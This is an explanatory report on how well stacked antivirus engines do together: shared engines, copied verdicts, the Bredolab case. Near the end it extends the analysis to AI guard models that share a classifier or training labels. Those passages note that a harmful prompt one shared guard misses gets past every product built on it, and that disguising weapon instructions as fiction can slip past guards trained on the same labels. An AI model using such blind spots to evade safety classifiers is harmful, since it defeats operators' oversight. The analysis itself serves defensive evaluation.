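| Triples that missed nothing | 52% | under 24% |
| Engines needed for over half of stacks to miss nothing | 3 | 6 |
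| Most engines that failed together | 14 | 31 |

Better engines made worse stacks because 31 of the 35 engines missed the same file on the same day. A stack could have a perfect record only if it included at least one of the four that caught it. If this had been the only joint failure in the study, a simple count shows that 48% of five-engine stacks and 55% of six-engine stacks would have missed nothing, and that the share would have passed 90% between 14 and 15 engines. Cukier and colleagues report that it took six engines to pass half and between 14 and 15 to reach 90%. The same count gives 22% for pairs and 31% for triples, which is higher than the reported shares, so other joint failures must have mattered there.

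A failure that wide can have happened on at most two file-days, because at least four of the eight best engines must have missed each one, and those eight had only 11 misses in total. So the finding that a buyer would need 32 engines to be sure of catching everything depends on one or two file-days out of about 20,000.

In this dataset, the best engines missed almost nothing, so someone choosing between these products could reasonably conclude that a second engine hardly mattered. A second engine was also likely to fail exactly when the first did, which matters to anyone who fears a single catastrophic infection.

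The new data also give less reason to expect that results from a few engines can predict how a larger set will perform. Cukier and colleagues did not fit a formula, but they noticed that their curve had a different shape from the one in the earlier study. If one or two files can determine most of the curve, its shape will depend on which files a researcher happens to collect.

### CloudAV

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) describes a multi-engine system at the University of Michigan that ran on computers in several departments' labs for more than six months. The researchers called its approach "N-version protection", after N-version programming.

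Each lab computer ran a small program that stopped any new file from opening and computed an identifier for it. If the system had already checked a file with that identifier, the computer used the stored result. Otherwise it sent the file to a central service, where ten antivirus engines and two behavioural detectors examined it in parallel. The service then returned a decision to open the file or quarantine it. It also recorded which computers had opened which files, so if an engine began detecting a threat a month later, administrators could find every machine that had already run it.

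Running so many detectors took fairly little computing power. The computers in a lab launched an average of 20,500 programs a day, but only 217 of these were different, so the service could answer more than 99.8% of requests from stored results. When it had to examine a file, it took about 1.3 seconds on average.

Keeping the engines off users' machines also reduced their exposure to security flaws in the antivirus products themselves. By 2008, researchers had found severe flaws in engines from nearly every vendor. The disadvantage was less privacy, because users' files had to leave their computers. Oberheide and colleagues thought this would be acceptable in many companies but perhaps not in a law firm.

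A single engine detected 83% of 7,220 malicious files collected over the year to November 2007, and CloudAV detected 98%. CloudAV therefore missed 2% of the files rather than 17%, or about one-eighth as many. The engines had been updated the day after the collection ended.

That is a big improvement, but it is also strong evidence that the engines did not miss files independently. Ten independent engines that each missed 17% of files would all miss the same file about twice in every hundred million, so they would almost certainly have caught all 7,220. But roughly 140 files got past CloudAV, even with the behavioural detectors running alongside the engines.

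The individual engines did much worse on recent malware. The two best, Kaspersky and BitDefender, each caught 78.5% of the files from the final week, while Avast caught 39.6%. Oberheide and colleagues reported that CloudAV's coverage of recent threats was 35% better than a single engine's. Combining engines could add more here than in the City studies, where many engines already caught over 99%.

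### Would the full products have done the same?

The City researchers treated each VirusTotal engine as the signature-based part of an antivirus product. The products' other components could catch more malware and might change which files two products both miss.

In *Comparing Detection Capabilities of AntiVirus Products*, Algaith, Gashi and colleagues (2016) tested nine vendors' antivirus products, both on VirusTotal and as full versions downloaded from the vendors' websites. They collected 3,605 malicious files in late 2013 and scanned them daily for a month. The VirusTotal version had the lower miss rate for seven of the nine vendors, although the researchers had expected the full products to do better.

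| Vendor | Full product missed | VirusTotal version missed |
|---|---|---|
| AntiVir | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| AVG | 0.06% | 1.74% |
| Comodo | 0.14% | 0.43% |
| F-Secure | 1.55% | 1.50% |
| Kaspersky | 1.98% | 1.95% |
| McAfee | 4.12% | 1.88% |
| Microsoft | 2.36% | 2.22% |
| Sophos | 2.41% | 1.66% |
| Symantec | 0.35% | 0.07% |

The difference was tiny for four of the seven. It was large for McAfee, whose full product missed 195 files the first time it scanned them, compared with 67 for the VirusTotal version. The full product took another three weeks to detect some of those files. This fits VirusTotal's account of vendors testing signatures on the site, and Algaith and colleagues guessed that vendors did this because they feared false alarms. AVG was the only vendor whose full product caught everything its VirusTotal version caught.

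In a 2020 study, Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison between 36 desktop products and their VirusTotal versions. They installed each product on its own virtual machine and scanned 236 harmless programs as well as their disguised ransomware. For 25 products the VirusTotal version caught a larger share of the malware, while for 26 the desktop version was more often right when it flagged a file. The desktop products were generally more cautious, which makes sense for software that can delete a customer's files.

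At first Zhu and colleagues disconnected the machines from the internet, so the products could not reach their vendors' servers. Reconnecting them changed the results of 13 products and narrowed the gap between the desktop and VirusTotal results, but did not close it. In one set of ransomware files, the desktop versions of three products, from ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360, flagged none of the files, while their VirusTotal versions flagged over 90%.

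On this evidence, the City studies probably make single engines look slightly better than the products people install, at least at catching malware. If so, a second product would have more left to catch. How much it would catch depends on how often full products miss the same files, and there is little evidence on that. In Algaith and colleagues' data, the hardest files got past eight of the nine VirusTotal versions but no more than six of the nine full products. This might mean that full products miss the same files less often, but nine vendors and one month of malware are too little data to be confident.

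## Antivirus brands that share an engine

A company that buys five antivirus brands may get fewer than five engines, because many vendors sell detection technology that another company built. The test laboratory AV-Comparatives covers 25 fairly well-known brands in its *List of Consumer AV Vendors (PC)*, and ten of them run on another company's engine.

| Engine | Brands on the list that use it |
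|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Bitdefender, Emsisoft, G Data, Tencent, Total Defense, VIPRE |
| Avast | Avast, AVG, Norton |
| Avira | Avira, F-Secure, TotalAV |
| Sophos | Sophos, ZoneAlarm |
| No outside engine listed | Dr.Web, ESET, K7, Kaspersky, Malwarebytes, McAfee, Microsoft, Panda, Quick Heal, Trend Micro, Webroot |

The 25 brands on this list use 15 different engines. Two brands picked at random have a 7% chance of sharing an engine. With three brands, the chance that at least two share an engine is 20%.

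### How one engine gets several names

Antivirus brands that share an engine usually do so under licence. The Romanian company Bitdefender (which VirusTotal spells BitDefender) runs a large licensing business alongside its own products and says it has about 180 licensees. They can buy a development kit, which is code to build into their own software, or have their software send queries to Bitdefender's servers.

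According to Bitdefender's *The #1 Ranked Antivirus Technology Gets Chosen for Its Performance* (2012), Emsisoft had 20 employees and more than six million users when it replaced another supplier's engine with Bitdefender's in October 2012. Emsisoft's chief executive said he switched because Bitdefender raised far fewer false alarms, updated smoothly and had one of the best detection rates.

Emsisoft also kept its own engine. Emsisoft (2015) explains that its product reads each file once and passes it to both engines, then labels Emsisoft's detections (A) and Bitdefender's (B). Emsisoft's analysts spent most of their time on cleaning up infections and on "potentially unwanted programs", such as software that shows advertisements or changes the user's search engine. Their engine made over 74% of the product's detections of unwanted programs. Emsisoft gives no such figure for outright malware,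 but its analysts' priorities suggest that it relied on Bitdefender to detect much of it.

The value of adding a second product therefore depends on which one the customer already has. A Bitdefender customer who adds Emsisoft gains whatever Emsisoft's own engine detects. Adding Bitdefender to Emsisoft mostly means paying for the same signatures again, though Bitdefender's full product may include components that it does not license to other vendors.

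Some sellers put their own name on another company's finished product. AV-Comparatives estimates that there are several hundred antivirus products, or perhaps thousands counting every rebranded one. Mergers also leave one engine with several names, because the new owner often keeps both brands. Avast and AVG merged in 2016, and AVG now uses Avast's engine.

A brand can also change its engine without changing its name. According to replies in the F-Secure user forum thread *What engines does F-Secure use ?*, the company licensed Bitdefender's engine, and an earlier generation of its products used AVP, Kaspersky's engine. F-Secure had designed its products so that it could swap engines fairly easily. AV-Comparatives now lists Avira as the supplier. A buyer who paired F-Secure with Bitdefender would once have bought the same engine twice, but wouldn't today.

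### Finding related engines from their verdicts

Vendors don't always disclose whose engine they use, so researchers have looked for engines that behave alike. Zhu and colleagues collected 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They chose 7,197 that at least one engine flagged on the first day and 7,226 that none did, without knowing which were actually malicious. They had 65 engines rescan every file daily until the end of September 2019 and obtained about 342 million verdicts, covering 378 of the 396 days.

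An engine's verdicts on one file form a sequence with one digit per day, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. Simply counting the days on which two engines' digits differ ignores timing. If one engine flags a file only on day 2 and another only on day 3, they differ on two days. The count would be the same if the second engine flagged the file only on day 10, even though its verdicts would then be less similar to the first engine's.

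To take timing into account, Zhu and colleagues cut each sequence into weeks and described each week with four numbers:

- how often the verdict changed from benign to malicious
- how often it changed back
- the longest run of malicious verdicts
- the longest run of benign verdicts

The paper illustrates the problem with three short sequences, which this table puts into weekly form:

| Engine | Week 1 | Week 2 | The eight numbers |
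|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0100000 | 0000000 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 0, 0, 0, 7 |
| B | 0000000 | 0010000 | 0, 0, 0, 7, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| C | 0010000 | 0000000 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 0, 0, 0, 7 |

They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists. This treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction). To calculate it, one multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two arrows. For A and B:

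similarity = (5 × 7 + 7 × 4) / (√77 × √68) = 63 / 72.4 = 0.871

The same calculation gives 0.995 for A and C, which flagged the file a day apart.

For each pair of engines, Zhu and colleagues averaged this score over all the files and subtracted the average from 1 to get a distance. They then grouped the engines using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each engine in its own group and keeps merging groups that lie within a chosen distance of each other. A small limit groups only nearly identical engines, and raising it produces fewer, bigger groups. Bins of two or four weeks gave similar results.

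### Five clusters and their causes

A limit of 0.01 produced the most clusters. Sixteen engines formed five of them, and the other 49 matched nobody that closely.

| Engines in the cluster | Known connection |
|---|---|
| BitDefender, Emsisoft, G Data, Ad-Aware, MicroWorld-eScan, ESET-NOD32 | Emsisoft and G Data license Bitdefender's engine. The evidence for Ad-Aware and eScan is weaker. None known for ESET. |
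| McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Microsoft, Cyren | The two McAfee engines come from one company. None known for Microsoft or Cyren. |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine at the time. |
| Avast, AVG | The companies merged in 2016. |
| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | Both come from one company. |

In the BitDefender cluster, an average pair of engines had a similarity above 0.99 on 98% of the files, compared with 97% in the McAfee cluster.

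The evidence that Ad-Aware and eScan license Bitdefender's engine comes from *Products using BD engine*, a thread on an enthusiasts' forum. One poster lists both as users of the engine, but warns that vendors don't always announce a change. The clustering makes the claim more plausible.

ESET is harder to explain. AV-Comparatives lists no outside engine for it. Zhu and colleagues show one file's verdict history, in which the other five engines were almost identical but ESET differed. In their smaller test of 2,071 Android apps over 46 days, the other five still clustered together, but ESET did not cluster with them. This pattern could come from a licence that covered only Windows, from an ESET engine that independently reached the same verdicts on Windows programs, or from one side copying the other.

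Microsoft and McAfee gave nearly the same verdicts on almost every file. This match is a harder problem for buyers, because those who checked licences and ownership would have found no reason to avoid pairing the two.

Other data also show that the list of known connections is incomplete. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) used 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 to measure how often each pair of 93 engines gave the same verdict. They then tried to reconstruct these agreement rates from a small number of groups of directly linked engines. Sixteen groups accounted for about 61% of the agreement, and Joyce et al. concluded that direct links such as licences, common ownership and copying could not explain the rest.

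That 61% doesn't measure how much agreement licensing causes, because engines that all recognise obvious malware would also agree with one another, and the method could count them as a linked group. The study is better evidence that relationships between engines change. Joyce and colleagues found that some engines became much more or less like the others within a few months, often for no reason the researchers could identify.

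The clusters from 2018 and 2019 are also out of date. ZoneAlarm has since switched from Kaspersky's engine to Sophos's. Norton now uses Avast's engine; its earlier engine, listed in the study as Symantec, did not closely match any other. Buyers need current information about which engine each product uses, and need to check it again when they renew a contract.

### What similar verdicts say about shared misses

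Similarity scores, like overall agreement, count shared misses and shared correct verdicts together. In the example, engines A and B score 0.871 whether the file was malicious or harmless.

Easy files also raise the scores. Half the files had no flags on the first day, and most of these stayed almost clean. The study's figures show that 6,975 of the 14,423 files never had more than one flag on any day of the year. At least 40 of the 65 engines flagged another 6,733 files on at least one day. Only 715 files, or 5%, fell in between. On most files, many engines would have agreed at least part of the time even if they were unrelated.

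Agreement on easy files can't explain the five tight clusters, though. All 65 engines scanned the same easy files, yet 49 of them were not within 0.01 of any other engine. Even if the 6,975 nearly clean files contributed no distance, two engines 0.01 apart overall would have an average distance of only 0.02 on the remaining files.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the limit to 0.2, the five clusters merged with other engines into one group of 28. This grouping is much weaker evidence because, by the same reasoning, two engines at this limit could have an average distance of nearly 0.4 on the files that more than one engine flagged. A buyer shouldn't treat those 28 engines as one engine, or even assume they share a supplier.

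A second engine can be useful even if its similarity to the first is very high. Suppose engine P missed 200 malicious files in this collection all year, while engine Q caught 100 of them from the first day and otherwise gave the same verdicts. Their average similarity would be 0.993, enough to put them in the same tight cluster, but adding Q would halve the number of malicious files missed. If Q had also missed all 200, it would add nothing, and the score would be 1, only 0.007 higher.

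Zhu and colleagues also checked the result on files they knew to be malicious or harmless, including their 120 disguised ransomware files, and the strongly correlated engines remained so. This makes it more likely that the clusters also miss malware together. But all 120 files came from four ransomware programs, and the paper gives no joint miss rates for the clusters. If two vendors' engines are in a tight cluster, that is a good reason to ask the vendors about their suppliers and to test their products together, but not a substitute for testing them.

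### Counting engines instead of brands

Suppose a company scans files with eight antivirus brands. Five rely entirely on engine E, and the other three each have their own engine. The supplier of E issues a faulty signature that matches a harmless installer. The same week, E misses a new piece of malware that the other three engines detect.

| File | Brands that flag it | Engines that flag it |
|---|---|---|
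| Harmless installer | 5 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| New malware | 3 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

An administrator who counts brands will find more support for blocking the installer than for blocking the malware. Counting engines reverses this, because the five brands share one engine, which wrongly flagged the installer and missed the malware.

Shared engines also weaken a stack under the one-out-of-n rule. Five brands with independent engines that each miss 10% of malware together miss 0.001%, but if three of the five share an engine, they miss 0.1%, a hundred times as much.

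Zhu and colleagues advise researchers to treat strongly correlated engines as "redundant votes" and give them less weight. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this in a tool that identifies a file's malware family. The tool has a list of products with known connections, and it counts two related products as one vote if they give the same family name. The list covers only connections that somebody has found, so the tool would not correct for a match like the one between Microsoft and McAfee unless someone added it by hand.

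Shared engines may also have affected the City University studies, which counted each engine on VirusTotal separately. When 31 of 35 engines missed the same file in 2012, some of the 31 may have been the same engine under different names. If so, fewer than 31 distinct engines missed it, and a buyer who avoided shared engines could choose a pair that does better than the average pair in those studies.

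### Guard products with the same model inside

Guard products can share technology even more easily, because several companies publish their guard models for others to run. Cloudflare sells a feature called Guardrails that checks traffic between a customer's application and an AI model. The feature uses Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated in August 2026. Seekr offers the same model to customers of its AI platform, according to its *Meta Llama-Guard model*.

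An operator who used both products together would be paying two companies for the same classifier. The products might give different verdicts if the operator set them to block different categories, but a harmful prompt that the classifier labels safe would get past both.

A guard product's name may not show whose model it runs on. Snowflake's safety filter, Cortex Guard, ran on Meta's Llama Guard 2 when it was released (Snowflake, 2024). Vendors can also change suppliers, as they do in antivirus. Cloudflare warns that it may replace the model behind Guardrails.

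Two different guards can also share a base model. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by further training Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, to classify unsafe content, according to Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b*. Another company could train its own guard from the same base model with different examples. Both guards might then struggle with a language or a form of disguise that the base model handles badly, although the extra training could also make them fail on different prompts. This is closer to Emsisoft's combination of a licensed engine and its own than to a simple rebrand. Only a test on the same harmful prompts would show how many misses the two guards share.

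Before paying for such a test, a buyer can ask each seller which model and version its product runs on and which base model that model came from. If two products run the same version of the same model, the buyer can drop one straight away.

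## Vendors that copied one another's verdicts

Even vendors that build their own engines can give the same verdicts if one copies the other's without analysing the file. VirusTotal makes this easy, because vendors receive the files their engines missed and can see which other engines flagged them. A vendor short of analysts could add a signature for any file that several competitors detect.

Vendors also had a commercial reason to copy, which the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab described in *On the way to better testing* on its research blog, Securelist. Computer magazines liked cheap tests with about a million samples, far more than anyone could check by hand, so testers classified most files by their source and how many engines flagged them. If several engines flagged a harmless file, a vendor that correctly passed it lost marks for a miss. Copying therefore protected a vendor's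 score even when the copied verdict was wrong.

### Kaspersky's test with harmless files

A German computer magazine was the first to test whether vendors copied one another's verdicts. It created one harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment with more files for a group of journalists who visited Moscow in January 2010:

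1. It created 20 harmless files.
2. It added a false detection for ten of them to its own engine and left the other ten alone.
3. It uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days.
4. After ten days it looked at the results. Other vendors now flagged all ten of the files that Kaspersky had falsely detected, and as many as 14 did so.

The files were harmless, so correct analysis could not have led the other vendors to flag them. Kaspersky accepted that aggressive heuristics, rather than copying, had probably caused some of the flags. The ten files that Kaspersky had not falsely flagged could have shown how many. If other vendors flagged those files almost as often as the rest, heuristics were mostly responsible, and if they hardly flagged them at all, the cause was copying. Kaspersky's account omits the results for those ten files, which makes the test much less informative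 than it could have been.

The rival vendor ESET, whose engine flagged none of the files, raised other objections on its blog, WeLiveSecurity. Several of the 14 vendors flagged only one or two of the ten files. At least one flagged all ten, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. The total number of false alarms must therefore have been well below 140, which is what there would have been if every vendor had flagged every file.

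ESET also cited a report by the journalist Larry Seltzer that at least two products flagged a "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET wondered whether the false detections had led vendors to write a rule that matched anything from that compiler. If so, Kaspersky was partly to blame for new false alarms. But these products may also have treated the compiler's output as suspicious all along, in which case they would have flagged Kaspersky's files without copying anybody.

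The two companies agreed on the basic problem. Magnus Kalkuhl, who had presented the test for Kaspersky, and ESET's David Harley accepted in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false alarms spread from vendor to vendor. They wanted testers to use smaller sets of properly checked samples, so that vendors could stop spending time on files that mattered only because a test might include them.

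### The harmless file that became "Bredolab"

Better evidence of copying came from an accident later that year. In March 2010 the Spanish vendor Panda published a harmless program called PandaCloudTestFile.exe, which let customers check that their antivirus software could reach Panda's servers. Panda set those servers to flag the file, so a customer with a working connection would see a detection. Panda then recorded how other engines on VirusTotal, some of which are listed below, began to flag it too.

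| Date in 2010 | Engine | Name it gave the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Panda | Trj/CI.A |
| 11 March | Symantec | Suspicious.Insight |
| 20 March | Kaspersky | Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl |
| 26 March | Fortinet | W32/Bredolab.DJL!tr.bdr |
| 31 March | Antiy-AVL | Backdoor/Win32.Bredolab.gen |
| 12 April | Quick Heal | Backdoor.Bredolab.djl |
| 5 May | McAfee | Bredolab!j |

Bredolab was a real malware family, but Panda's file was unrelated to it. After Kaspersky made this mistake, another 22 engines had flagged the file by mid-May, and 14 of them called it some form of Bredolab. Fortinet and Quick Heal used the same variant letters as Kaspersky.

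Those names make the case convincing. Several engines might independently flag an unusual little program as suspicious, but they would be very unlikely to assign it to the same wrong family, let alone the same variant. The other eight engines used different names, so they may have flagged it independently. The 22 engines also came from at most 19 companies, since three were McAfee's and two were Trend Micro's.

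Kaspersky had complained about copied detections in January, and in March one of its own detections was copied. It removed its detection of the file by early June, after Panda publicised the case.

Boris Sharov, chief executive of another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a test his company had run more than three years earlier. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small modifications and told the laboratory that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half the products did, although Dr.Web never had. Sharov concluded that many vendors were just following others. His evidence is weaker than Panda's, because he was recalling a test of only two files and his company competed with the vendors he criticised. The products that flagged the files later could also have done so because of their own heuristics.

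### The allegation that Kaspersky planted false alarms

If vendors trust each other's verdicts, anyone who can cause one false alarm may be able to cause many. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees, whom it did not name, had accused the company of deliberately causing false alarms this way for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Kaspersky had targeted Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other rivals, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly in revenge against companies he thought were copying his software.

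According to the former employees, Kaspersky's engineers would take a common, legitimate program, insert malicious code and send the altered file to VirusTotal anonymously. Rivals would correctly flag the altered file. If it looked enough like the original, their engines might also flag the original and disable it on customers' computers.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign. It said that it had been a victim itself in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and that leading vendors had met privately in Berlin in 2013 to discuss the attacks. Two weeks after its first report, Reuters described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to want revenge on AVG through false alarms. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine and that the sources were disgruntled.

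Someone certainly carried out attacks of this kind. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's antivirus software had quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled a doctored copy. His team then found thousands of doctored files. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples, about four a year for four years. But Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky to the printer incident. Symantec had also investigated, and one of its managers said in SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors* that the company had some suspects and Kaspersky was not one of them. The accusation against Kaspersky therefore rests mainly on two anonymous people and some disputed emails.

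The attacks made vendors more careful. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, which tests antivirus products, told SecurityWeek that false alarms used to spread between products very quickly, but this had become considerably less common in the previous year or two. VirusTotal also began collecting details of legitimate files from major software companies so it could warn antivirus vendors when an engine had probably flagged one by mistake. The stories from 2010 are good evidence that vendors copied one another, but copying is probably less common now than they suggest.

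### VirusTotal's new rule in 2016

VirusTotal changed its rules in response to a different complaint, that companies could pay for automated access to its results without putting their own engines on the site. These companies could see other vendors' verdicts without sharing their own.

Many older vendors believed that some newer ones were taking advantage of this. These "next-generation" companies said they detected malware by its behaviour and dismissed traditional antivirus as dead. The security writer Graham Cluley, in SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*, accused some of them of using VirusTotal as their detection engine while criticising the vendors who supplied its verdicts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry* also mentions a rumour that some products did little more than check whether VirusTotal had seen a file before.

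On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* announced that a company with a scanner would have to add it to the public site to receive other engines' results. New scanners would also need a certificate or independent reviews from testers who followed the industry's standards. The post also reminded vendors not to copy each other's signatures without checking the files themselves.

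Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies commentators had accused, replied that it used VirusTotal to obtain samples and did not rely on the verdicts. The head of SentinelOne, another accused company, wrote that many people suspected the older vendors had orchestrated the change because they felt threatened. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Software Security Suffers as Startups Lose Access To Google's Virus Data* (2016), the older vendors had pushed for the change. In the same report, Andreas Marx, who ran the testing laboratory AV-TEST, predicted that detection scores would drop for companies without access.

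Marx was speaking within days of the change, before anybody could have measured a fall in scores that would have shown how much these companies depended on other vendors. The rule required companies to contribute an engine in return for other vendors' verdicts, but it did not stop them from copying those verdicts once their engines were on the site. VirusTotal relied on its guidelines, and on reports of abuse, to control how companies used the verdicts.

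### Engines that follow and engines that lead

Panda's record and Kaspersky's test covered only a handful of files. Zhu and colleagues studied 14,423 files for a year and looked for copying by measuring which engines changed their verdicts soon after others did.

They counted engine j as influenced by engine i if j changed its verdict on a file within seven days after i had made the same change. The influence score is

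influence of i on j = times j followed i's change within seven days / total changes by i

If engine i starts flagging 100 files, and engine j starts flagging 40 of them, each within a week of i, then the influence of i on j is 0.4. Zhu and colleagues calculated separate scores for changes from benign to malicious and from malicious to benign. Windows of two or four weeks instead of one gave similar results.

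Four engines, AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure, followed almost all the others, but they differed in which engines they followed most closely. For example, only Comodo strongly followed Cylance and Qihoo-360, and only AegisLab strongly followed Microsoft. No engine led all the others, but Ikarus had the highest total influence on changes from benign to malicious. For these changes, 49 of the 65 engines led more than they followed, so the other 16 did most of the following.

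AegisLab and F-Secure appeared to copy their competitors, but they also changed their verdicts more often than any other engine, and an engine that changes its verdicts frequently will often appear to follow others by chance. AegisLab made 359,221 changes during the study, about nine times the average. That is about 25 per file, and roughly half must have been from benign to malicious. If these had been spread evenly over files and days, AegisLab would have started flagging a given file in up to 23% of weeks, whatever other engines did, compared with under 3% for an average engine. The score doesn't subtract these chance matches, so some of AegisLab's apparent following is probably coincidence.

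The same problem affects the leaders. Ikarus was one of the five engines that changed their verdicts least. If it changed a verdict only when it had found something definite, other engines would often find the same thing soon afterwards, and Ikarus would look influential even if no other vendor was copying it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a second kind of influence, in which engine j switches to a verdict that engine i has already given for seven days. A vendor that regularly checked competitors' verdicts and adopted them might leave this pattern. The effect was weak, but this is poor evidence against copying because their scoring method guarantees low numbers. They divided the number of cases of influence by the number of seven-day stretches in which i's verdict stayed the same, including overlapping ones. If i flagged a file on all 378 days of data and j copied it on day eight, there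 would be one case of influence and 372 stretches, for a score of 0.003.

In a repeat of the study on Android apps, the four strongest followers became leaders. This could happen if vendors copied each other only on the kinds of malware they knew least about. It could equally happen if each vendor analysed everything itself but worked faster on its own speciality.

Even a perfect record of which vendor changed its verdict first could not show that the others copied it, because VirusTotal sends the same files to many vendors. Suppose Ikarus flags a new file on Monday and VirusTotal passes it to ten vendors whose engines missed it. If all ten analyse it carefully and add detections by Friday, they will appear to have followed Ikarus. Zhu and colleagues warn that engines may also react at different speeds to the same outside blacklist. Two brands that share an engine could also produce this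 pattern if one installs the supplier's updates a few days late.

Planting a false detection on a harmless file avoids much of this problem, because a vendor that analyzes the file carefully should not make the same mistake. Someone could measure how much vendors copy today by repeating Kaspersky's test with several hundred files and also publishing the results for the files with no planted detection.

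### Copying, convergence and shared intelligence

Vendors that end up with the same verdict on a file may have got there in quite different ways.

| | What vendor B starts with | What B does | If vendor A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A's verdict | Adopts it | B makes the same mistake |
| Convergence | The same file that A has | Analyses it separately | B may get it right |
| Sharing intelligence | The file and A's findings | Checks the findings, then decides | B has a chance to notice |

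Sharing intelligence is not always clearly distinct from copying verdicts. Kaspersky said that it had scanned suspicious files with competitors' engines for years, and that if ten of them called a file a "Trojan downloader", its analysts knew where to start. This is sharing intelligence if an analyst then examines the file. It becomes copying when there are too many files for analysts to examine and an automated system accepts the ten verdicts without further checks. Kaspersky admitted that its own engine had sometimes flagged files because of other vendors' verdicts.

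Convergence is the most useful of the three to someone reading a VirusTotal report, because each vendor that flags the file has judged it separately. It still makes engines more alike, because the vendors all improve their engines using the same files.

### Why ten copied votes count as one

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. Engine A flags 90 of the malicious files and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Nine other vendors copy all of A's verdicts.

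The company now sees 189 files with ten flags each. Of these, 99 are harmless, so even with ten flags, a file has only a 48% chance of being malicious. The chance would be the same if the company had used only A. The other nine engines flag a file whenever A does, whether A is right or wrong, so their flags don't help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

Suppose the company drops the nine copies and adds one engine that is as accurate as A but makes its mistakes independently. Both engines will flag the same 81 malicious files and, on average, one harmless file. A file flagged by both is therefore about 99% likely to be malicious, so two independent flags are much stronger evidence than ten copied ones.

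The copies don't reduce misses either, since all ten engines let through the same ten malicious files.

### What sharing gains and what it costs

Vendors still have good reason to share their discoveries. Suppose vendors A and B each detect 80 of 100 malicious files through their own work, and their misses are independent. Then B catches 16 of the 20 files that A misses, and both miss the other four. If they start sharing everything they find, each will detect 96.

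With sharing, someone who has only one of the two products misses four files instead of 20. Someone who runs both still misses the same four, but no longer gains anything from the second product, which used to catch 16 files that the first one missed.

So a high correlation between two engines isn't always a bad sign. Sharing raises the correlation here by removing the misses that only one engine made, which a second engine could have fixed. A buyer who saw only the correlation would think the pair had got worse.

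The danger is that B will stop doing its own analysis. If B waits for A's verdicts, nobody finds the 16 files that only B used to catch, and both products miss the same 20 files. A customer who subscribes to both has then lost protection. The older vendors' complaint in 2016 was fair on this point, because a company that only uses other companies' verdicts adds nothing to what the industry can detect.

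However, there is a decent argument that vendors have to divide up the work. Readers debated this in the comments under KrebsOnSecurity's article, and one pointed out that no company could analyse the 100,000 or more new samples that appeared every day. Two vendors that each examine half of the samples and trust each other with the rest will find more malware than two that duplicate each other's work. But neither vendor then checks the other's verdicts for mistakes. If each wrongly flags a different ten harmless files, both end up with all 20 false alarms, and a rule that blocks a file only when two vendors flag it would block all 20 instead of none.

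### Guard models trained on another model's labels

Guard models can learn to copy another model's verdicts during training. A developer needs thousands of prompts and responses labeled as harmful or harmless, and having an existing language model label them is much cheaper than paying people to do it.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for 17 languages. Much of its training data is translated from WildGuardMix, an English dataset that the Allen Institute for AI built for its own guard, WildGuard. In *WildGuard* (2024), Han, Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the training examples and compared a sample of its labels with human judgments. PolyGuard and WildGuard come from different research groups and use different base models, but both were trained partly on GPT-4's verdicts. For NVIDIA's *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), people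 did some of the labelling and a panel of language models judged the safety of responses.

Guards are most likely to learn the labelling model's consistent errors. If the labelling model usually marks instructions for making a weapon as harmless when they appear inside a short story, every guard trained on its labels may learn to allow such stories. If it too often marks harmless medical questions as harmful, the guards may all block those questions. Random errors do less damage because the correct labels on similar examples outnumber them.

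Still, a guard that learns from another model's labels depends less on that model than a vendor that copies verdicts depends on its source. The guard has to generalise from its examples to new prompts, and its base model and other training data affect how it does so. Two guards trained on labels from the same model can therefore disagree, and either may catch something the labelling model would have missed.

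Inherited mistakes may last longer in guard models, though. Kaspersky could correct its Bredolab mistake by deleting one signature, and vendors that had copied it could do the same. If OpenAI corrects a blind spot in a later model, a guard trained on the old labels will keep it until its developer relabels the data and retrains the guard.

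## New malware: late detection and disagreement between engines

A vendor can copy a verdict only after another vendor has reached one. When a malicious file first appears, each engine has to rely on its existing signatures and rules, and some engines catch the file only days or weeks later. A second engine could help most during this period, but whether it does depends partly on what is new about the file.

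### New files, new variants and new families

People use "new malware" for three different things:

- A new file has contents that no vendor has seen before, so its hash matches nothing on record. Changing one byte of an old file is enough to create one.
- A new variant is a modified version of known malware. Its author may have added a feature, or used a tool to disguise the same program.
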